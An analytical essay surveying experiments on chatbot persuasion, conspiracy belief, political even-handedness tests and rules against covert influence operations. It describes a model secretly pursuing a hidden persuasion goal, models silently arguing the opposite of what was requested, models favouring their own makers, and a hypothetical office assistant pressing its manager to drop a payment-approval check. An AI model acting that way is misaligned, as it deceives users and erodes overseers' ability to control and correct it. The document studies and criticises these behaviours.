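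A conversation with the chatbot lowered belief in a person's chosen theory by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else, and by about 6 points compared with a plain list of the known facts. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was public about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often urged people to wait for information, asked them questions and pointed them towards credible sources. So a chatbot can change minds without presenting many facts, though these effects were smaller than those in the political experiments.

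A filter for manipulation might have blocked some of what the AI wrote. One of its techniques was to describe the harm that conspiracy theories do, and Costello and colleagues give this example: "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." Google DeepMind's researchers define an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they have acted immorally or harmed others. The quoted sentence arguably does that, even though most people would be glad to see the conversation succeed.

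In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
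| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model was given no instruction about accuracy, arguing against a theory was not reliably more persuasive on average than arguing for it, although it produced more of the very large changes in belief. OpenAI's safeguards made hardly any difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. People who heard the case for a theory found the model more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against, and came away trusting AI more, so users' satisfaction is not a reliable guide to whether a chatbot is treating them well.

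Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to spread the theories by nearly two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them stayed about the same. This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication doesn't make political chatbots more persuasive. The difference is probably that a private-school tax has plenty of true arguments on each side, so a model loses little persuasiveness by sticking to them. Nearly all the theories that participants named were false, so few true claims support them. If so, an accuracy rule mainly weakens the case for positions that depend on falsehoods and has little effect on ordinary political argument.

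The remaining 4.6 points may come partly from the false claims that still got through, about 6% of the total, but a model can also mislead by choosing accurate facts that make a false theory look plausible. The library leaflet that omits the $60 cost misleads in the same way.

The researchers also report that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Refusing protects people more completely than an instruction to be accurate, but it requires the model to judge a position before any argument for it has been made. The fact-checker rated about 2% of participants' theories as true, and a model that refused to argue for any of the theories would have refused to argue for those too.

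These experiments support one premise of the free-speech objection, that people can answer a harmful message with a better one. After one chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers had a second chatbot correct every false claim, and belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, reached every participant and addressed exactly what each had read, which seldom happens after a private conversation with a chatbot.

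### Changing minds and getting people to act

Facts play a smaller part in persuasion when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which chatbots tried to get British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The prompts that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated.

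The researchers compared eight strategies. Asking the model to give information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals and warnings that people would regret doing nothing, raised it by 23.7 points. This is the best evidence in the political experiments that a rule aimed only at false or doubtful facts would miss some effective persuasion.

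The plain information prompt still achieved about two-thirds of the combined prompt's effect, and the remaining third should not be treated as the share due to manipulation. The most successful single technique, at 21.2 points, was getting people to form a specific plan for acting, which volunteers do when they ask supporters what time they intend to vote. Most of the conversations' effect was also on the behaviour of people who already agreed with the cause. Campaigns have always tried to get supporters to act on their own opinions, and it is hard to see how this threatens supporters' judgement unless the method is deceptive.

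### What would a filter catch?

Even a perfect filter for emotional tricks, one that removed every appeal to fear or guilt and every slur on an out-group, would let most of the persuasion through, including persuasion by a model that was concealing its purpose. Google DeepMind's policy experiment offers rough evidence for this, because the hidden-goal model used far fewer of these cues and still had roughly four-fifths of the effect on people who initially disagreed. A real filter would also block some blameless advocacy, because experts, lay annotators and the automated judge can't agree on the doubtful cases.

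A filter for persuasive power has the opposite fault, because it would react most strongly to conversations full of checkable claims. In another experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, professional canvassers raised the average donation per person by about 7 pence. An AI model instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve raised it by about 21 pence, so the filter would flag that model. If the library volunteers tested two chatbots, one that used slogans and one that explained the opening hours, the services and the cost to each household, the second would probably change more votes and be blocked first. The free-speech objection is right about any rule that restricts political argument for being effective.

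But the same experiments undermine the objection's assumption that people can weigh what they hear. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones when a model supplied dozens in a few minutes. If developers left persuasion entirely alone, they would have to accept that the most persuasive political chatbots may also be among the least accurate, without their audiences noticing.

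Checking factual claims avoids the worst problems of both filters. It targets something that machines can recognise fairly well, and it weakened the case for false conspiracy theories with little effect on the arguments against them. It doesn't help with forecasts about what a bill will do, and it can't detect the supermarket's chatbot, because every claim that chatbot makes is accurate.

The clearest evidence about that chatbot is in its instructions, not its conversations. In Google DeepMind's experiment, nine out of ten of the hidden-goal model's responses on policy contained no cue, and the people it talked to thought it was fairly balanced. It was covert because the researchers had given it an instruction that the participants never saw. A business that builds a chatbot on a developer's model normally also writes instructions that users don't see, and the developer can often read them.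 A developer looking for concealed advocacy would learn more from one set of these instructions than from thousands of polite, factual replies.

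## Can a rule against manipulation treat political views evenly?

Suppose OpenAI replaced its ban on campaign emails with a narrower rule against inventing supporters, faking credentials and concealing who pays for a chatbot. The library volunteers could then send their email, while the supermarket would have to disclose its role. Both campaigns would still want to know whether OpenAI applied the rule neutrally, a word people use in at least three senses.

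The least demanding kind of neutrality is neutral wording, where the rule names no party, candidate or opinion. Anyone can check this by reading the rule, but a neutrally worded rule can still restrict one side more than another. California's law on election deepfakes named no party, yet its ban on false images that lowered confidence in an election would probably have restricted people who had just lost more than people who had just won.

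Equal errors are a stricter standard, which a company meets by missing the same share of each side's manipulative messages and wrongly flagging the same share of each side's other messages. Equal effects would require the company to block the same number of messages from each side. Critics who accuse a company of bias often have equal effects in mind, because they can count blocked messages.

### Equal errors lead to unequal flags

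Suppose the Yes and No campaigns in a referendum each send 10,000 messages, and 200 of the Yes messages and 400 of the No messages are manipulative. On both sides, the company's detector catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Yes side | No side |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Manipulative messages | 200 | 400 |
| Manipulative messages flagged | 180 | 360 |
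| Other messages flagged | 98 | 96 |
| Total flagged | 278 | 456 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 35% | 21% |

The detector has the same error rates for both sides, but it flags 178 more messages from the No side. Honest campaigners on the two sides lose almost the same number of messages, so almost all of the gap is messages that the company was right to flag. The Yes side also has a complaint, because it sends fewer manipulative messages and so more than a third of the flags on its messages are wrong.

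If each side sends *N* messages, of which shares *p* and *q* are manipulative, and the detector catches a share *c* of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the gap between the two sides' flagged messages is *N*(*c* − *f*)(*q* − *p*). The gap is zero only if both sides manipulate equally often or the detector flags manipulative and other messages at the same rate.

The company could force the totals to match, but only by making its error rates unequal. To cut the No side's flags to 278 without changing its false flags, the detector would have to miss more than half of that side's manipulative messages. To raise the Yes side's flags to 456, it would have to flag 2.8% of that side's honest messages instead of 1%. Equal totals would also reward cheating, because a campaign could double its messages with invented nurses, knowing the company would have to let most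 of the extra ones through.

Equal errors therefore seem the fairer standard, but outsiders can't see errors. A journalist could count 278 flags on one side and 456 on the other, but the same totals would result if each side had sent 200 manipulative messages and the detector had wrongly flagged 2.8% of the No side's honest ones. The company would say that the No campaign manipulates more, but a biased company would say the same. To settle the matter, someone has to read the messages and decide which were manipulative, and the two campaigns may not agree on who that should be.

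### When one side's chatbot gets more facts wrong

The referendum is invented, but researchers have found a difference between left and right that would have a similar effect. In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, asked them how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the person's views. Unlike the version of Gemini with a hidden goal, this chatbot was used openly, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

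Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* printed with the study, that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale after three rounds of messages. That is more than an average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive with a candidate's opponents than with supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points in roughly six minutes.

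The researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere, with larger effects:

- *Canada*: about 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that supported either the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre.
- *Poland*: about 2,100 people talked to one that supported either the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki.
- *Massachusetts*: 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and opinions moved by more than 10 points.

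The first three sample sizes come from Scientific American. *Peer Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, a page on the aggregator Particle News, gives a shift of about ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* includes a plausible explanation for the difference, that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about their candidates.

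Lin and colleagues then checked thousands of the chatbots' statements. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the pattern was especially strong for the pro-Trump model.

The finding is fairly robust in that it held across countries and language models, and every chatbot was instructed to be factual. But it covers only three national elections, with one right-wing candidate in each, and models might make fewer errors when arguing for a different conservative, or about a policy instead of a person. It also covers only text that models wrote, so it doesn't show that conservative campaigners ask for falsehoods or that conservative voters believe more of them. One possible cause is the text that models learn from, since 404 Media notes that right-leaning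 politicians and ordinary people tend to share more inaccurate information online. A conservative who distrusts fact-checkers will probably distrust that explanation too, because measuring inaccuracy online also requires someone to judge what is accurate.

A rule against false claims names no side, but it would restrict the right more even if the developer's checker made equal errors on both sides. How much more depends on what the developer does about a false claim. Suppose each side requests 1,000 leaflets with five factual claims in each, and the model gets 5% of the claims wrong for one side and 10% for the other, at random. If the developer withholds every leaflet that contains an error, it withholds about 226 from the first side and 410 from the second. If it has the model correct the errors instead, it changes about 250 claims for the first side and 500 for the second, and delivers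 all 2,000 leaflets.

Correcting claims is clearly better here, because the model made the errors. A conservative volunteer who asked for an honest leaflet shouldn't lose it because the company's product made something up. Correcting the leaflet shouldn't make it much less persuasive, either. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand said that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but false claims didn't seem to be the reason they were persuasive.

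Each party could read the same figures in its own favour. People on the left would say that the rule is neutral, that one side's case contains more errors, and that removing them is the point of checking facts. People on the right would say that a company in San Francisco trained a model on newspapers hostile to conservatives, appointed a checker that trusts those newspapers, and then announced that conservatives were wrong more often. The totals can't settle who is right. To help settle it, the company could give the disputed claims to two panels, one chosen by each party, without saying which candidate each claim supported. If both panels called most of the same claims false, the complaint about the checker would look weak. If they didn't, the company would know that its accuracy rule includes some political judgement.

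### Swapping the sides

A developer can also test a model directly by giving it two requests that differ only in the side they take. A model that writes a strong essay for a Republican health policy should write an equally strong one for a Democratic health policy. This avoids the problem of unequal campaigns, because the tester chooses the requests for both sides.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from 13 November, used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The requests included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

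- *Even-handedness*: whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether the model acknowledges counterarguments.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

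Anthropic had something to gain from a good result. It publicised the test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted, and the federal order on neutral models makes a reputation for balance commercially useful. But Anthropic published its data and grading instructions, and it reported two competitors ahead of its own models. It also tried other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

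Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share a bias. The graders also disagreed about what counts as help. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so its score of 66% is the least certain.

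The comparison between companies is also rough. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions it uses on its own website, which tell the model to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Companies that build products on Claude can replace those instructions, so people using those products may get less balanced answers. The test mostly covered American politics and looked only at single replies to short requests.

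Small biases would be hard to detect even in a test of this size. If a model refused 3% of one side's requests and 4% of the other's, 1,350 pairs would yield about 40 refusals against 54, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in six. With 10 million real requests from each side, the same bias would mean 100,000 extra refusals.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one version refers to the government's "racist border militarization" and another to a country that "is being invaded". GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the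 user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without a good reason.

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. The models stayed objective on almost all neutral questions but became less objective on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The models may be more willing to go along with liberals, or OpenAI's staff may simply have written more provocative liberal questions, since it is hard to measure whether two questions are equally provocative.

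OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

OpenAI's test provides little evidence about how the company polices persuasion. It counts a refusal as biased only if the Model Spec doesn't justify it, and the Model Spec forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. If ChatGPT wrongly applied that rule more often to one side's leaflets, a grader that accepted the stated justification would record no bias. Anthropic's test is more relevant, since it includes requests for persuasive writing and counts any refusal, but it mostly measures how a model treats legitimate requests. To check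 whether a model makes equal errors on both sides, a tester would also need pairs of manipulative requests, such as one to invent a nurse who praises a health bill and one to invent a nurse who condemns it.

One of the traits Anthropic has trained into Claude since early 2024 is a refusal to write "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" or be used for political advertisements. Its usage policy, however, has allowed ordinary campaign content since September 2025. Anthropic describes these traits as examples and says it revises them, but a model that still had this one would tend to refuse to write leaflets that the policy permits. The word "unduly" also leaves the model to judge how much influence is too much.

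Human readers may notice a slant that automated graders miss. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Because both parties saw it, the slant is harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But the study measured perceptions, and an answer can look slanted because the evidence favours one side. When the researchers asked for more neutral answers, many models could produce ones that users found more neutral, so some of the slant probably comes from choices that developers could change.

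### What models refuse, and what they write instead

The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, tested eight models in August and September 2025 for its report *"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025). Each model received the same 64 lawful but controversial requests, of which 24 were for the arguments behind a position and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one. The topics included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. The researchers counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal.

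Most models readily explained arguments but were less likely to write posts. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every request for arguments but only 68% and 58% of the requests for posts, respectively. The only models that refused to give arguments came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. Alibaba's model accepted 53% of requests overall, the lowest share. Refusals had fallen since the centre's first test in February 2024, when Anthropic's model accepted 36% of requests and Google's 46%.

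The table puts these results beside Anthropic's for the five companies that appear in both tests. Some of the model versions differ.

| Company | Even-handedness, according to Anthropic | Requests accepted, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 100% (Grok 4) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 73% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
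| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 95% (Llama 4) |

Meta's model accepted nearly every request but had the worst score for even-handedness, so a permissive model isn't necessarily balanced. Such a model may write a post for each side but put more effort into one. A model that refuses often can still be balanced if it refuses both sides equally. The acceptance rates combine the two sides of each question, so they measure how much speech a model withholds but not whether it withholds more from one side.

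Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues work for a centre that campaigns for free expression, and they chose the requests themselves. They submitted each one only once, in English. Their results are a useful check on the companies' own tests, but 64 requests are too few to rank models that differ by a few points.

In another chapter of the report published by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tried to avoid hand-picked topics. They started with 50 random headlines from 30 American news sites, ranging from the Daily Kos on the left to Breitbart on the right. They used AI models to turn these into 264 opinion questions, then asked four models to answer each question both yes and no and to write a social media post for each answer.

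None of the models refused a request, but some wrote the opposite of what the researchers asked for. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model each argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for "yes", they argued "no" 11% and 13% of the time. Gemini reversed only 3% of the "no" posts and Grok 6%, and each reversed 2% of the "yes" posts. As in the other test, the models failed to do what was asked far more often with posts than with plain answers.

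One of the questions was whether the government should preserve $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. When asked to argue that it shouldn't, DeepSeek's model produced a post calling public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture". A neighbour who opposed the library volunteers' measure might get similar treatment. On three of the five questions about public funding, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model each produced a "yes" post when asked for a "no" post. The models didn't flag the reversals. Anyone who read the posts would notice, but a campaign that generated posts automatically could publish several before someone looked.

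These reversals don't show a consistent political slant. GPT-4o also resisted writing that Elon Musk should face consequences if he funded Democrats, and arguing that a professor's suspension for comments about Gaza was no threat to academic freedom. Some topics had only five questions, so a single odd answer moved that topic's reversal rate by 20 points. Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to classify which side each post took, and it matched human coders 89% of the time. Its mistakes could explain part of the lower reversal rates, but they are unlikely to explain the 22%, because the same classifier rarely found reversals by Gemini and Grok.

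### A bias that left and right might both miss

Tests that swap Democrats for Republicans won't detect a model that favours its own maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies for this bias, using 206 news stories, each embarrassing for one of those companies. Their 25 request templates included asking whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other models scored how favourable each answer was.

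Finke and Casper's statistical model adjusts for two things that would distort a simple comparison of scores: some companies have worse scandals, and some models are more favorable to every company. Suppose Grok is 0.3 points more favorable about its maker, xAI, than about other companies, while other companies' models are 0.2 points less favorable about xAI than about the rest. These gaps run in opposite directions, so Grok's partiality is roughly their sum, or half a point. Finke and Casper rescaled the result so that a model that always praised its own company and always condemned the others would score 1.

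| Company | Estimated partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No significant effect |

Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses in advance, and their four positive results are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.00001). In one example, they showed Grok 4.3 a post about Grok checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked what the user should do about xAI, Grok answered "No changes needed." Few users would see a pattern in one such answer, and the researchers needed thousands of answers to establish one.

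The cause is unknown. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including employees' writing in the training data. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the habit by itself. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial. This may be a real improvement, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain because they are based on relatively few stories.

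This bias matters for a rule against manipulation because AI companies have become a political subject. If a citizens' group asked for a leaflet that demanded stricter AI laws and cited the worst scandals of the model's developer, a partial model might judge it unfair a little more often than an otherwise identical leaflet about an oil company. The model could have this bias even if Democrats and Republicans both found it balanced between them. Finke and Casper suggest that developers train their models to disclose the conflict of interest, which Claude already did in a small share of answers.

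### Is approximate neutrality enough?

Full political neutrality seems impossible, and the companies' own tests show some of the reasons. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. It adds that fewer models pass as a test requires more kinds of balance. A tester has to choose which topics to include, how much weight to give each and which positions to treat as opposites. Anthropic weighted every topic equally, although voters care about some far more than others. Even the answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score a perfect zero on its scale.

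More fundamentally, balance is sometimes wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", and to be accurate about everything. Hardly anyone wants a model to give equal space to a false election date. But somebody has to decide which questions are open, such as whether immigration lowers wages, and people on each side tend to regard their own view as established fact. A model also serves countries with different political centres. A position on health care that is moderate in Canada can be radical in the United States.

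To enforce a rule about political speech, a company needs to make the same decision about a message as it would if the message supported the other side, even if its own view of immigration or health care isn't neutral. Paired tests can measure how often it does. Some critics might conclude that a company which can't be neutral shouldn't enforce any such rule. But tax offices can't inspect every kind of business equally well, and few people think that nobody should check tax returns. People want to know how large the mistakes are, whether they consistently favour someone, and whether anyone can correct them.

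An AI model has to come closer to even treatment than a human does, however. If 500 newspaper editors reject slightly too many letters from one party and 500 others reject slightly too many from its rival, readers across the country still see a reasonable mixture. Finke and Casper note that a model's biases repeat identically across a vast number of copies, so they don't cancel out. A lean of 2 percentage points would be unremarkable in an editor but could matter a good deal in a model that half the country's campaigners use.

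Whether a company can get close enough also depends on the rule. If the rule forbids invented nurses, people from both parties can look at a sample of the company's decisions, agree about nearly all of them and count the errors on each side. If the count shows that the detector misses more fakes from the left, the company knows what to fix. If the rule forbids "excessive" fear, the two parties will disagree about which decisions were errors, so they will calculate different error rates from the same sample. Moving the detector closer to one party's idea of balance would then move it further from the other's.

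## Can severe manipulation be guarded against without judging opinions?

Because rival parties can agree about invented nurses more easily than about excessive fear, several proposed safeguards ignore the opinion and look at something easier to check, such as the speaker's methods, the number of accounts he runs or the name of whoever pays him. Four cases show how well this works:

- *The campaign chatbot.* The library volunteers run a chatbot that argues for their ballot measure. It opens by telling voters that it is an AI speaking for the campaign, and its arguments are accurate.
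- *The fake residents.* A consultant who supports the library runs 200 social media accounts under invented names. Every fact they post about the library is true.
- *The vaccination poster.* A public-health body uses a genuine photograph of a child in intensive care to frighten parents into vaccinating their children.
- *The office assistant.* A company has an AI model pay its bills, and a manager must approve each payment. The model keeps urging her to drop this check, though nobody asked it to.

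### Whose message is it?

In the first three cases, people want to say something and may use AI to say it, so they lose some of their ability to speak if a developer refuses to help. Nobody loses anything comparable when a developer trains the office assistant to stop lobbying its manager, because no person wrote, requested or endorsed that message. The free-speech objection is therefore much weaker there, and a developer can consistently give campaigners wide latitude while strictly limiting its models' lobbying on their own behalf.

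If a volunteer asked for a leaflet arguing that companies should give AI models more freedom, the leaflet might contain the same sentences as the assistant's plea. The developer should help with the leaflet because a citizen asked for it. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to check who started the argument, which it can often do from the conversation and the model's instructions.

A model has an aim in this sense if it regularly pushes people towards a result that neither its user nor the business running it asked for, whether or not it has conscious wishes. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) note in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that training on people's preferences can reward flattery and make users more dependent on AI advice, without anyone telling the model to do either.

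Google's safety framework draws a similar line. It classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model, and covers misaligned models separately. For misaligned models, it sets a level at which a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The office assistant fits better in this second category. The manipulation threshold then applies mainly when a person uses the model to influence others, which is where the free-speech objection is strongest.

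The manager does have an interest in hearing good arguments, whatever their source. Suppose the assistant points out that she approved its last 400 payments unchanged, and that skipping the check on bills under $50 would save her an hour a week. That could be true and useful. But she can get the same information by asking, as long as the developer trains the model to answer honestly. Her interest doesn't extend to the model hiding its mistakes, inventing deadlines or trying one colleague after another until somebody agrees. The model may also work in thousands of other offices, where the same habit could weaken this check too.

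A developer could abuse the distinction. If it disliked its model's answers about tax, it might claim they reflected the model's own aims and train them away, and millions of people would no longer get those answers. The stricter rule should therefore cover only uninvited or concealed pressure, not answers that people asked for.

The distinction is harder to apply when a model's makers have chosen its opinions. Suppose a church builds a chatbot on a large developer's model to argue for its faith. The church, rather than the users, chose the message, but people who open the chatbot may want to hear it. A developer that blocked it would be restricting the church's speech. Largely the same applies to a company that openly gives its own model a political slant, but a company that hides the slant is doing what the supermarket did with its chatbot.

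An opinion that a developer chose for its model can be difficult to tell from an accident of training. For example, some models go easier on their own makers than on other companies, and nobody outside those companies knows why. Developers could publish the opinions they have deliberately given their models and defend those as their own speech. They would then have no free-speech reason to keep any other slant that an auditor found.

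### Thresholds for severe harm

Ordinary campaigners would notice a threshold like Google's only if a model reached it and they then had to verify their identity. Most people could put up with that, but it would be a serious problem for a whistleblower who can't safely give a name.

Thresholds for severe harm deliberately leave out much manipulation. The fake residents could deceive a whole town without causing anything close to severe harm. Google also considers what rival models can do, so if another company's public model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, Google may decide that releasing its own adds little risk. That reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company followed it, safeguards could weaken just as the ability to manipulate became common.

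Elections show why a "severe harm" standard doesn't keep politics out completely. Suppose a chatbot with a concealed sponsor talks to 50,000 voters and gets 1 in 100 to switch sides. Those 500 switches would overturn any lead smaller than 1,000 votes but make no difference in a landslide. A test before release might measure how many voters switch, but not how close the election will be. The developer also has to decide whether a changed result is a severe harm. It can stay neutral if it objects to deceiving voters whoever wins, but not if it worries only about victories it considers dangerous.

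### Rules on means

A company can forbid particular methods of persuasion, whatever cause they serve. The best candidates are impersonating real people, fabricating evidence, hiding a sponsor and exploiting somebody in a crisis.

These rules burden some legitimate speakers. A novelist who wants an invented nurse's diary or a satirist who wants a speech in the mayor's voice asks for much the same text as a fraudster does. The developer could help both writers and label the results, although labels would make some satire less funny.

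The rule about people in crisis needs narrow wording. A chatbot shouldn't recruit a woman to any political movement while she is describing plans to kill herself. Milder crises are harder to judge. A payday lender and a debt charity may both write to people who have just lost their jobs, and an AI developer can tell exploitation from help only by judging the offer. If a political party wrote to the same people about tariffs, the developer would have to judge the party's trade policy. So the rule should cover emergencies such as suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but not political appeals to people who have lost their jobs.

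Rules on the means of persuasion allow the vaccination poster because the photograph is genuine. They would also allow opponents of the vaccine to use a genuine photograph of a child who reacted badly to it. Suppose an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the disease, and the vaccine causes a serious reaction in 1 child in a million. The opponents' photograph could frighten parents far more than the risk justifies. To block it but allow the poster, the company would have to compare the two dangers and conclude that one side is right, which is a judgement about content even though these numbers make it an easy one.

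### Rules on conduct across accounts

Investigators can catch the fake residents without reading what they say about libraries, because one person is pretending to be 200 people. OpenAI already enforces a rule of this kind. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

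That report describes ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute. The accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that the site had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, sometimes naming the wrong author. Much of this was real scholarship, so a filter that checked only factual claims might have passed it, even though the operation deceived readers by borrowing authority and hiding its origin.

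In another case, OpenAI banned accounts involved in a debate that affected its own business. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. One produced comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and had links to a network that was probably spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI called the debate about AI and technology policy legitimate and objected to the operators hiding who they were. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds evidence about conduct, including invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas and requests for code to automate logins.

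A rule against fake personas applies whether or not data centres raise electricity bills. But OpenAI needs data centres, and outsiders can't tell whether it searches as hard for fake accounts that praise data centres as for ones that criticise them. Neither case shows that such a rule has prevented severe manipulation. OpenAI found no evidence that the Chinese operations had reached a meaningful audience. The Russian operation's posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

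Rules on conduct can hurt people who need to hide. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, so the operators used VPNs, which conceal a user's location, and told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. A Russian dissident might do both to stay out of prison. A company can protect her by letting people write under a false name and acting only when one person is pretending to be many people. It will still miss operators who divide their work among several companies' models, since each company sees only part of the network.

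### Does disclosure reduce persuasion?

Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from making an argument, and it gives listeners more information to judge it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The best recent evidence suggests that this disclosure barely reduces persuasion.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies in the week before the rule took effect. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, but the researchers varied what people saw on the screen.

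| What people saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked with one, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages, from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between those attributed to an AI, those attributed to a human expert and those left unlabelled. Labels might matter more on social media, where people often can't tell who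 or what wrote a post.

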